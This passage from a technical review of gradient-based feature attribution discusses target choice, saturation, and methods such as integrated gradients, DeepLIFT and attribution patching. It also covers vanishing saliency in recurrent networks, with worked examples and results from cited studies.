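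Yu and colleagues found that the same factor had a large effect in a related task, tracing a language model's answers to the training documents that taught it the relevant facts. This task requires differentiating with respect to the model's weights instead of its inputs. In one test, 50 documents stated each invented fact, and the researchers measured what share of those 50 each method ranked in its top 50. A simple gradient method found 1% with the cross-entropy loss and 35% with the log-odds. Cross-entropy had suppressed the contribution of words that the model predicted confidently, which were often the words that stated the fact. For input rankings, the effect will depend on how much the model's confidence varies between examples.

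### Adding the same function to every logit

Altitude in the engine example illustrates a general weakness of differentiating a single logit. Adding any function g of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves the probabilities, the reported class and the loss the same. The addition multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g), which cancels in the division.

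Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logit gradients are meaningless on their own. Adding the same quantity to every logit in the engine model would not change any diagnosis, but it could change the ranking. Subtracting three times the altitude would remove altitude from the ranking, and adding 100 times the fan-inlet temperature would put that feature first.

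The training loss is also the same for every version, so it does not determine which one training produces. Lerma and Lucas note that two training runs could therefore produce classifiers that behave identically around a given input but rank two features in opposite orders.

This shows that logit gradients can be arbitrary, but not whether they are in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of image classifiers often look sensible. They interpret each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, which measures how typical an image is of a class. On this view, a logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. They hypothesise that the gradients look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

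To test it, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary classifier and reached 78.0% accuracy. The second was trained to bring its implicit density closer to the data, a technique called score matching, and reached 72.2%. The third was trained to do the reverse and reached 74.9%. The fourth was trained with a penalty on large gradients and reached 76.6%.

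The researchers then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients marked as least relevant with the image's mean pixel value. Accuracy fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most for the third network. Because some networks might be less sensitive to missing pixels, a second experiment removed pixels only from the ordinary network's inputs, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose them. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the pixels irrelevant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

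The second result suggests that the apparent quality of logit gradients depends partly on how well they reflect the data, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to describe the model. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all. The experiments cover only images, so they don't show how misleading logit gradients are for sensor records.

A function added to every logit cancels in a logit difference and has no effect on probabilities or losses, so the objection doesn't apply to those quantities. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also uses the logit minus the average of all logits, which removes the added function too. Nor does the objection apply to a model with a single yes-or-no output, because its one logit equals the log-odds. Analysts who have already ranked features by a logit can check the result by differentiating the average of all the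 logits. If a feature has a much larger slope there than in the logit differences, its high rank comes mainly from a change shared by all the logits, which softmax cancels.

Srinivas and Fleuret raise a separate problem with loss gradients. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its slope. For example, a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and an angular frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10. The same could happen with any target, because a gradient measures the slope at a single point. They add that loss gradients are so small for examples the model predicts confidently that noise from training can easily dominate them.

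### Comparisons on real models

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of target changes the ranking when the model, prompts and attribution method stay fixed. The model answered 120 questions, and Nguyen ranked each prompt's tokens by their effect on the logit, log-probability or probability of each output token. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

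The last figure comes from integrated gradients, which Nguyen computed along a path from a blank input to the real one. The plain gradients of a probability and its logarithm rank features identically on any one example, but the probability changes along the path, so it weights some parts of the path more than others, much as it weights examples in an average. Similarly, in the one image Lerma and Lucas show, the two targets gave almost the same heatmaps with methods that take the gradient at a single point, but visibly different ones with a method that follows a path.

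They recommend using probabilities in general, but logits for methods whose gradients tend to vanish when the model is confident. The question remains open for images. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) finds limitations in both probabilities and logits and proposes a new target to overcome them.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs that change the model's whole predicted distribution, rather than a single class. They find the direction in the last hidden state along which the distribution changes most, and differentiate movement in that direction. They can't use the gradient of the distance between the old and new distributions, because that distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero. They also differentiate a measure of the model's confidence.

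In tests that removed words from the input, these two targets outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Liu and colleagues also gave a language model numerical time series to continue. The confidence target highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent readings in a chaotic series, and the later part of a random walk.

A comparison of attribution methods is fair only if they all explain the same quantity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore requires this of all methods tested on one model. Otherwise, two rankings could differ because the analysts differentiated different quantities, rather than because one method is better.

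### Adding up many output steps

For a monitor that gives a diagnosis every second, summing the logits or losses of all steps before differentiating saves thousands of backward passes. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of their signed gradients, so one reading's opposite effects on different outputs cancel.

Suppose a monitor responds to the change in temperature since the previous second, and very slightly to pressure:

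logit_s = temp_s − temp_(s−1) + 0.01 pressure_s

Each temperature reading raises one logit by 1 and lowers the next by 1. When the logits are summed over a flight of 11,300 seconds, all the temperature terms cancel except the first and last. The summed-gradient score is therefore 2 for temperature, compared with about 113 for pressure. If each logit is differentiated separately and the absolute values are added, temperature scores about 22,600 and pressure still scores about 113.

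Loss gradients can cancel across time steps even when a reading pushes the logit in the same direction at every step. Suppose a high temperature reading raises the fault logit both before and after a fault begins. Before the fault, the correct label is healthy, so the higher logit increases the loss. Afterwards, the correct label is faulty, so the higher logit reduces the loss. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 at both steps, and the fault logit minus the healthy logit has a slope of 3 with respect to the reading, the two loss gradients are 0.6 and −0.6. They sum to zero, although the reading affects both diagnoses.

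Running a separate backward pass for each output step avoids the cancellation, and using only a sample of the steps reduces the computation. The summed target is still the right choice for finding what changes the total, such as the average risk over a flight.

When a model generates symbols one at a time, the log-probability of the whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its symbols, so the same cancellation can occur. Each symbol also becomes an input for the next, so the analyst has to decide whether earlier symbols can receive credit. In Nguyen's experiments, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question 25%. Someone who ignored the earlier output in this ranking could wrongly conclude that the question had little influence.

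### Gradients through discrete codes

Some models convert continuous signals into discrete codes. An encoder turns a stretch of the signal into a vector, and the model replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook. *InstructTime++* (2026) converts time series this way so that a language model can classify them.

Choosing the nearest code is a step function, so ordinary backpropagation stops there. *Compression Through Time* (2026) explains that the usual solution is a heuristic called the straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing derivative with a surrogate. During the backward pass, it copies the gradient from the chosen code to the encoder's vector, as if the two were the same. *DiVeQ* (2025) describes this as assuming a slope of 1 between them. The Gumbel-softmax instead replaces the hard choice with a smooth random mixture of codes that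 becomes more discrete as a temperature setting approaches zero.

The surrogate can mislead. Suppose the codes are 0 and 1, the encoder returns 0.4, and the output is five times the chosen code. The model picks code 0, and the straight-through slope is 5. Increasing 0.4 by 0.05 doesn't change the output, while increasing it by 0.2 selects code 1 and raises the output by 5 instead of the 1 implied by the slope. The slope would also be 5 if the encoder returned 0.1, which is much further from the switch. If the output were the square of the code, the slope at code 0 would be zero, although switching to code 1 would change the output.

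These estimates are useful in training, where many small updates only need a workable direction. A ranking based on them, however, describes a smooth substitute for the model. To find which readings determine the choice of code, analysts can instead differentiate the difference between the squared distances to two codes. In the example, this difference is z² − (z − 1)² = 2z − 1, where z is the encoder's value. It changes sign at 0.5, where the model switches codes. If a model predicts codes as its output symbols, it has a logit for each code, and the choice of which quantity to differentiate is the same as for any other classifier.

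Discrete choices inside a model cause a similar problem. Nguyen's language model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Integrated gradients should add up to the total change in the target, but the median discrepancy was 47% with 200 steps when the selected experts could change along the path. Keeping the original experts throughout reduced it to 17%.

### Reconstruction loss

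Models trained without class labels often have no logit to differentiate. In *Modelling learning dynamics in autism therapy through explainable multimodal representation learning*, Akinwumi, Qian and Ojo (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input was movement data from 15 therapy sessions, cut into 255 windows of eight video frames. Each frame had 528 distances between pairs of body joints and three measures of overall motion.

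The team sorted the compressed windows into six clusters, which they interpret as recurring behaviours. To find the important features, they differentiated the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt window is from the original. The distances from the left wrist to the left ankle and from the neck to the back of the head were among the top features.

The discrete output here is the cluster, which is not directly connected to the reconstruction loss. A joint distance can strongly affect the loss without moving the window towards another cluster. The difference between the window's squared distances to two cluster centres would be a better quantity to differentiate, as with discrete codes.

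Reconstruction loss also gives higher ranks to features that the model rebuilds badly. For small errors, the slope of the loss used in this study is proportional to the error. Suppose the network rebuilds one distance with an error of 0.01 and passes on 90% of any change in it, but rebuilds another with an error of 0.5 and passes on only 20%. If each distance affects only its own reconstruction, the gradients are proportional to 0.009 and 0.1. The second distance ranks far higher, although the network captures the first much better. Confident examples nearly disappear from cross-entropy gradients in a similar way.

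Akinwumi and colleagues found that the importance scores were fairly stable across five training runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical proportions. But all five runs used the same target, so this agreement can't show that the target was suitable. They left testing the removal of the top features for future work.

They also use the reconstruction error itself to find important moments. It was highest in the first and last frames of the windows, which they suggest may reflect transitions in behaviour, such as the opening of a session. However, consecutive windows overlap by four frames, so the first frame of most windows is also the fifth frame of the window before, where the error was lower. The error therefore probably depends more on a frame's position in the window than on what the child was doing.

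## Saturation: decisive features with small gradients

The second premise behind a gradient ranking is that a feature's local slope indicates the effect of a realistic change in that feature. The slope can overstate or understate that effect. It understates it under saturation, when a feature has already pushed the model's response onto a flat stretch, so a slight further change in the feature barely alters the response even though the feature helped produce it.

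A function with one input shows how wide the gap can be:

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

The output is 0 at x = 0 and 0.993 at x = 1. The slope is 5 exp(−5x), which falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1. Using the slope at x = 1 to predict the effect of setting x to 0 gives a drop of 0.034, but the actual drop is 0.993, about 30 times as large.

This can change a ranking. Suppose the model has a second input, y, which adds 0.1y to the output, and both inputs are 1. The slopes are 0.034 for x and 0.1 for y, so y ranks first. But setting y to zero lowers the output by only 0.1.

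Averaging over examples makes the problem worse. The slope is 3.03 at x = 0.1, so an example with this weak signal counts 90 times as much towards the average score of x as an example with x = 1. If x is a symptom of a fault, the flights with the clearest symptom contribute least to the average.

### Redundant evidence

Saturation can also arise because several inputs supply the same evidence. Consider

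f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1.5. The sum is 3, well above the cap of 1, so both slopes are zero. Removing a leaves 1.5, which is still above the cap, and the same goes for b. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The output therefore depends entirely on these two inputs, although neither has a gradient and neither matters if we remove it alone.

In a sequence model, the redundant inputs can be readings from one sensor. Suppose a fault score adds up how far a temperature exceeds its normal value and stops rising once the total reaches 1. If 1,000 successive readings are each 0.01 units too high, the total is 10. The gradient for every reading is then zero, so the summed-gradient score is zero for the only feature the model uses. Restoring 900 of the readings to normal would reduce the total to 1 and leave the fault score unchanged.

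### Where sequence models go flat

The gates of an LSTM use the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), whose slope is σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)). This slope is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5, but only 0.0099 when it is at 0.99. Suppose a pressure reading contributes 4.6 to the forget gate's input u, and all other contributions cancel. The reading raises the gate from 0.5 to 0.99, so the network keeps nearly all of its cell state at that step instead of half. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope at 0.99 gives an estimate that removing the reading would lower the gate by 0.046, but the gate would fall by 0.49. This underestimate arises within a single step, before any fading of the gradient over many steps.

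A ReLU unit returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its gradient is zero when the input is negative. This hides features that keep a unit's output at zero. If a unit computes ReLU(a − b), with a = 3 and b = 5, its output is zero, and so are its gradients with respect to a and b. If b were 0, the output would be 3.

Attention weights come from a softmax, which can also saturate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when only one key changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve. At a weight of 0.99, the slope with respect to the key's score is therefore 0.0099, the same as the forget gate's slope with respect to its input.

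The output probability also flattens when the model is confident, but that shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor. A saturated gate or attention weight is harder to deal with because it shrinks only the gradients that pass through it, whichever output the analyst differentiates.

Decisive features often have small gradients in the model's most confident predictions. A confident diagnosis usually rests on strong evidence, which pushes gates and attention weights towards their limits, or on agreement between several sensors, which makes each one redundant. High confidence doesn't always mean small gradients, since the logits of a linear model have the same slopes however confident the prediction is.

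### Measuring differences instead of slopes

The most direct remedy is occlusion, which replaces a feature with a baseline value and reruns the model. In the first example, replacing x = 1 with 0 gives the correct difference of 0.993. In the second, occluding one input at a time gives a difference of zero for both a and b. To find redundant features, the analyst has to remove them together, but 17 engine features have 131,072 subsets.

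DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, called the reference, but needs only one backward pass. It runs the model on both inputs and records how much every internal value differs between the two runs. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of the difference in its output to the difference in its input. With a reference of a = b = 0, the sum a + b differs by 3 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/3. Each input differs by 1.5, so its score is 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

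One drawback of DeepLIFT is that it can assign different scores to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025, *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*). For example, ReLU(a − 1 − b) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − b) are equal whenever b ≥ 0. With a = 3, b = 1 and a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in the first version, but 2 and −1 in the second.

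Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this because it uses only gradients of the whole function. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the change in each input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, analysts approximate the integral from gradients at several points. For the first example, with a baseline of 0, five evenly spaced points give the following slopes.

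| Position of x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3.033 | 1.116 | 0.410 | 0.151 | 0.056 |

Their average is 0.953. Averaging ten points gives 0.983, and the exact integral is 0.993. Most of the total comes from the steep part near the baseline, which the ordinary gradient at x = 1 misses.

The exact result must be 0.993 because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Analysts can use this property to check whether they have used enough steps. With five points, the attributions fall short by 0.040. Completeness applies to signed attributions, so it no longer holds if an analyst takes absolute values before summing a feature over time.

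The first example is a weak test of an attribution method. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a function depends on only one feature, every method that is complete and gives zero to features with no effect must assign that feature exactly f(x) − f(x′). The second example is more informative. The path from a = b = 0 raises both inputs together, and both slopes are 1 for the first third of the path, until the sum reaches the cap. Each input therefore receives 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

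SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients, which smooths out erratic slopes. It helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach a steeper region. In the first example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the average slope from 0.034 to just 0.056. In the second, the same noise almost never brings the sum below 1, so both slopes remain practically zero.

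| Method | Score of x in the first example | Scores of a and b in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.034 | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | 0.056 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0.993 | 0 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.993 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.993 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

### The baseline problem

Integrated gradients attributes the difference in output between a baseline and the actual input, so the attributions depend on both. If the baseline for x in the first example is 0.5 instead of 0, x receives only 0.075, because the output has already risen most of the way at x = 0.5. With this baseline, y ranks first again in the version with 0.1y, provided the baseline for y is still zero.

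*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average of the data and samples from the training set as common baselines. For an engine fault, the average row of a healthy flight at the same altitude and throttle setting would be easier to defend than a row of zeros, which describes no working engine. But even sensible baselines can produce different attributions. Yavari and colleagues cite work by Sturmfels and others in which black, white, blurred and random baselines made integrated gradients highlight entirely different parts of the same image.

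Integrated gradients can also return zero. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with the input (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1). The value inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2 along the path, so every gradient is zero. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1, with x₂ still at 0, would make the output 0.1.

Integrated gradients divides the difference in output between the two ends of the path among the features. Here the output is zero at both ends, so zero is the correct attribution. Completeness also guarantees at least one nonzero attribution whenever the two outputs differ. But the example does show a limitation, because integrated gradients doesn't show whether a feature could change the output somewhere beyond the path. For that, the analyst needs a baseline that represents the alternative of interest, such as a flight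 that does have the fault.

A nonzero score can also be wrong, because the path may pass through regions that are irrelevant to the final output. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 neural networks with hand-set weights. Each network detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule, so the researchers knew exactly which atoms mattered. In one version, the output was 1 if the pattern was present and 0 otherwise, so it was flat around every real molecule.

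On this version, absolute gradients summed within each atom became much less accurate, as did gradient times input. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. The test favoured this method because a baseline of zeros is equivalent to removing the atom in these networks. Even so, it made mistakes in about 15% of molecules for one of the remaining patterns. For another, it scored a carbon atom outside the pattern higher than some atoms inside it. Scaling this carbon alone never changed the output, but its gradient was briefly positive partway along the path, where all the atoms were partly present. Matuszek and colleagues stress that they can't say how common such errors are in trained networks.

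### Adding curvature

Another idea is to use second derivatives, which measure how quickly each slope changes. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of inputs. A feature with a tiny slope may still have noticeable curvature, which suggests that its slope is larger nearby.

In the first example, the second derivative at x = 1 is −0.168. Including it when predicting the effect of setting x to zero raises the predicted fall from 0.034 to 0.118, still far from the actual 0.993. In the second example, the second derivative is zero, so including it changes nothing. The same is true of the ReLU example that Pramanik and colleagues use to motivate their Hessian-based method.

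Their method, HETA, scores how much each earlier token in a text contributes to a language model's next token. It combines three quantities:

score = attention flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

The attention flow traces how much information can reach the predicted token through the attention layers. The curvature term estimates the size of the token's part of the Hessian. The masking effect, a form of occlusion, is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the token is hidden.

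Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods by perturbing tokens according to their scores and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted. One of the datasets, LongRA, places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". On one of the two measures, where higher is better, the methods scored as follows on LongRA.

| Model | HETA | Integrated gradients | Best other method |
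|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 10.3 | 1.87 | 2.05 |
| Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion | 10.8 | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 9.9 | 0.13 | 1.55 |

HETA also led on the other two datasets. Its lead was smaller on one of them, a set of short biographies, where it scored 3.80 on GPT-J and the next best method scored 1.91.

A further test used 2,000 passages that each joined an irrelevant piece of a story to a science text containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant words in the science text minus the share on the story. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J and integrated gradients scored −0.34. But Pramanik and colleagues define HETA's attributions as non-negative and state that they normalise them to add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1. The reported numbers must be on a different scale from the formula, which makes the size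 of HETA's lead hard to interpret. Two language models labelled the relevant words, although the caption to the results calls the labels human annotations.

The team reports that removing any of HETA's three parts made the results worse, so the gains can't all come from curvature. The masking term already measures a finite change directly. Curvature also takes a lot of computation. The team approximated the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens, and for the largest model they calculated it only in the last six layers.

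### Saturated attention inside language models

The best-documented cases of missed features come from research on which internal components of a language model produce a given behaviour. In a method called activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, such as in one name. They then replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second and measure the change in the output. Each component needs a separate run, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for one 70-billion-parameter model reading a 1,024-token prompt.

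Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. It multiplies each component's gradient by the difference between the component's two activations. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, and it can fail in the same way. For example, if a change of prompt lowers an attention score by 6 and so reduces the attention weight from 0.99 to 0.20, the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06.

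Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, especially among the queries and keys in its attention layers. They removed many of them by recalculating the softmax with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

Recalculating the softmax deals with a flat curve but not with redundancy. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe an attention head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. If either of the first two scores drops, the softmax moves the weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output doesn't change. They derive the gradient for the score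 of position j:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here z is the output, s_k is the attention weight of position k, and g_k is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. When all positions with substantial weight have the same g, the differences cancel and the gradient nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

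Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass, so that positions with different values gain weight and the differences no longer cancel. For example, if the third score is 6 below the other two, its weight rises from 0.0012 to 0.024. GIM also makes changes at normalisation layers and at products of two values. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, it scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. The softmax change may not account for most of the improvement. When the researchers ranked input words instead, leaving it out often made little difference and sometimes improved the results, while leaving out the change for products usually did much more harm.

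*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead corrects the estimate with second derivatives of the whole network. Earlier corrections focused on the component itself, but Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Because a single correction can overshoot, they also split the change into five smaller steps. The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes a sentence with the right person's name.

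| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |

One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

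The last two rows suggest that saturation is not the only source of error. For a single component, integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. But on the name task with Pythia-410M, its error was no lower with 35 steps than with 10.

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in this comparison, despite beating it on the other benchmark. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang measured the effect of replacing one component at a time, whereas GIM is designed to estimate what happens when redundant components change together. In the example min(1, a + b), replacing either input alone has no effect, so any method that gives either input credit will be wrong by Zhang and Wang's measure.

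Other recent methods rely less on the gradient at a single point. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that adapts to the model and avoids saturated regions. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking by training. At each step it chooses at random how many components to keep, partly replaces the others with their values from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. Because many components change at once, the effect of a redundant component can be detected when its substitute is missing.

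This method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up and about 0.25 for a random order. The benchmark gives most weight to large sets of components. On a measure that rewards small sets, Arora and colleagues found that the scores were closer, with integrated gradients slightly ahead for some types of component.

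## How gradients fade and mix across time steps

The third premise, that adding up absolute slopes over time keeps what matters for a ranking, has two problems. The sum loses the signs, and the slopes in a column may not be comparable, because the gradient for an early reading passes through many more calculations than the gradient for a late one.

### A product of step-to-step slopes

In a recurrent network, backpropagation through time gives the slope for a reading at step t as a product:

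∂y/∂x_t = ∂y/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_(T−1) × … × ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t × ∂h_t/∂x_t

Each time step between the reading and the output multiplies the slope by one factor. If every factor is 0.9, 50 steps multiply the slope by 0.9^50, or about 0.005. If every factor is 1.1, 50 steps multiply it by about 117.

Suppose a model runs for 60 steps, and its hidden state keeps 90% of its value at each step. Its gates let in feature a only during the first ten steps and feature b only during the last ten, both with a weight of 1. The summed gradient is then 0.034 for a and 6.5 for b. Feature a would need a weight 194 times as large to match b's gradient.

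Fading doesn't reorder features that enter the same hidden unit at every step, because it shrinks their slopes equally. But if feature a enters a unit that keeps 90% of its value per step and feature b enters one that keeps 99%, the sums of their slopes over 60 steps are about 10 and 45. Features therefore tend to rank higher by this sum when the model stores them for longer, as well as when it reads them later.

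### Lost information and small slopes

A low score for an early feature can be correct. In the 60-step example the state is linear, so the slopes hold for changes of any size. Raising all ten readings of a by 1 changes the output by only 0.034, because almost none of their effect on the state remains by the last step.

In other networks the information survives while the slope disappears. Consider a single hidden unit that starts at zero and follows

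h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1) + x_t)

If the first reading is 1 and the rest are zero, the unit settles at about 0.96; if the first reading is −1, it settles at about −0.96. The first reading therefore determines the output however long the sequence is. Yet the unit is saturated, so each further step multiplies the slope for the first reading by about 0.17. Ten steps later, that slope is about 0.00000002, while the slope for the latest reading is 0.083, over four million times as large. The gradients therefore wrongly rank the latest reading above the first, even though a latest reading of −1 would only lower the unit to 0.72, without changing its sign.

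The same problem arises when anyone infers the length of a model's memory from how far back its gradients reach, as one marine study does.

The tanh unit can preserve a large change while small ones fade, because it doubles small differences near zero and can therefore hold one of two values. In a contractive network, large changes fade too, because each step multiplies the difference between any two hidden states by at most a fixed factor ρ below 1. Song (2026) shows in *The Cost of Long Memory* that in such a network the forecast's dependence on new information from j steps ago is at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). A vanishing gradient in this kind of network does mean that the information is gone. Song also shows that accurate forecasts of a series with slowly fading memory require ρ to be close to 1.

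For a trained network of unknown type, the practical check is to change the early readings by a realistic amount and rerun the model.

### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

"Saliency" is a common name for gradient-based importance. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that it vanishes over time even in LSTMs, whose gates are meant to preserve information. They differentiated one hidden state with respect to the previous one and dropped the terms that contain recurrent weights, which die out if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. This leaves

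∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) ≈ o_t (1 − tanh²(c_t)) f_t

where o_t is the output gate, c_t the cell state and f_t the forget gate. With an output gate of 0.9, a cell state of 0.5 and a forget gate of 0.99, the factor is 0.70. Over 50 steps it shrinks the slope to about 0.00000002.

This product overstates the fading, because the cell state also passes directly from one step to the next. On that route, only the forget gate applies at every step, and the other two terms apply once, at the end. With the same values, the factor after 50 steps is 0.43. How much gradients fade in an LSTM therefore depends on its learned gate values, so the experiments matter more than the derivation.

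The researchers generated sequences of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew which cells carried the signal. The block lay in steps 0–30, 30–70 or 70–100. The next table shows the overlap between the gradient map and the data, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
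|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM averaging its hidden states | 0.007 (99.9%) | 0.038 (100%) | 0.033 (99.9%) |
| LSTM with attention over hidden states | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The ordinary LSTM barely beat guessing on the early block. It never learned to use the signal, so a saliency map that ignores the early steps is correct. The researchers still use this dataset as their main example of vanishing saliency. The middle block is better evidence, because the overlap was zero even though the accuracy of 98.6% shows that information from step 70 or earlier reached the end.

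The overlap measure has two weaknesses. It compares the map with all the data, noise included, so even a map that marked only the block would score well below 1. It also falls when all the gradients are small, wherever they lie. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers used precision and recall instead, and again found that an ordinary LSTM's gradients identified the signal better the later it appeared in the sequence.

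### Brain scans and input-cell attention

The 2019 study also used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. An LSTM used the activity of 360 brain regions to classify whether a person was playing a gambling game or doing a memory task. Each sequence had 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 steps of rest. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it held no usable information about the task.

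Nevertheless, more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring 10% of cells came from the rest period. Removing that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. When the researchers instead removed the cells identified using a modified LSTM, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The ordinary LSTM had relied on earlier activity that was ranked too low when scored by its own gradients.

The modification is called input-cell attention. At each step, an ordinary LSTM receives only the current row of the table. The modified version receives several weighted averages of all the rows so far, using learned weights. Every row therefore connects directly to the last step, and its gradient doesn't have to pass through all the steps in between. When the researchers added this attention only to the last ten steps, the gradients reached further back than in an ordinary LSTM but still vanished eventually.

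Input-cell attention can't fix the ranking for a model already in use, because it requires training a different network, which may rely on different readings.

### The 2020 benchmark

Many sequence models have short paths from each time step to the output, so fading can't explain every failure. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. It compared ten attribution methods with a random ranking. Six use gradients or backpropagation, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT. The others remove or shuffle inputs, or estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of other features.

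The synthetic sequences had 50 features and 50 time steps. The researchers used ten layouts for the informative cells, such as a fixed block, a block that moved between examples, a few features that mattered most of the time, and a short period in which most features mattered. They combined each layout with seven kinds of background series, from pure noise to periodic signals, which gave 70 datasets. They also presented images of handwritten digits as sequences, one row of pixels per time step. The published results cover only models with accuracy above 95%, which excludes models that never learned the signal.

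For each map, the team selected the highest-scoring cells until they made up a given share of the total score. Precision is the share of the selected cells' score that falls on informative cells. Recall is the share of the informative cells' total score that was selected. The team also replaced the selected cells with fresh background values and measured the drop in accuracy.

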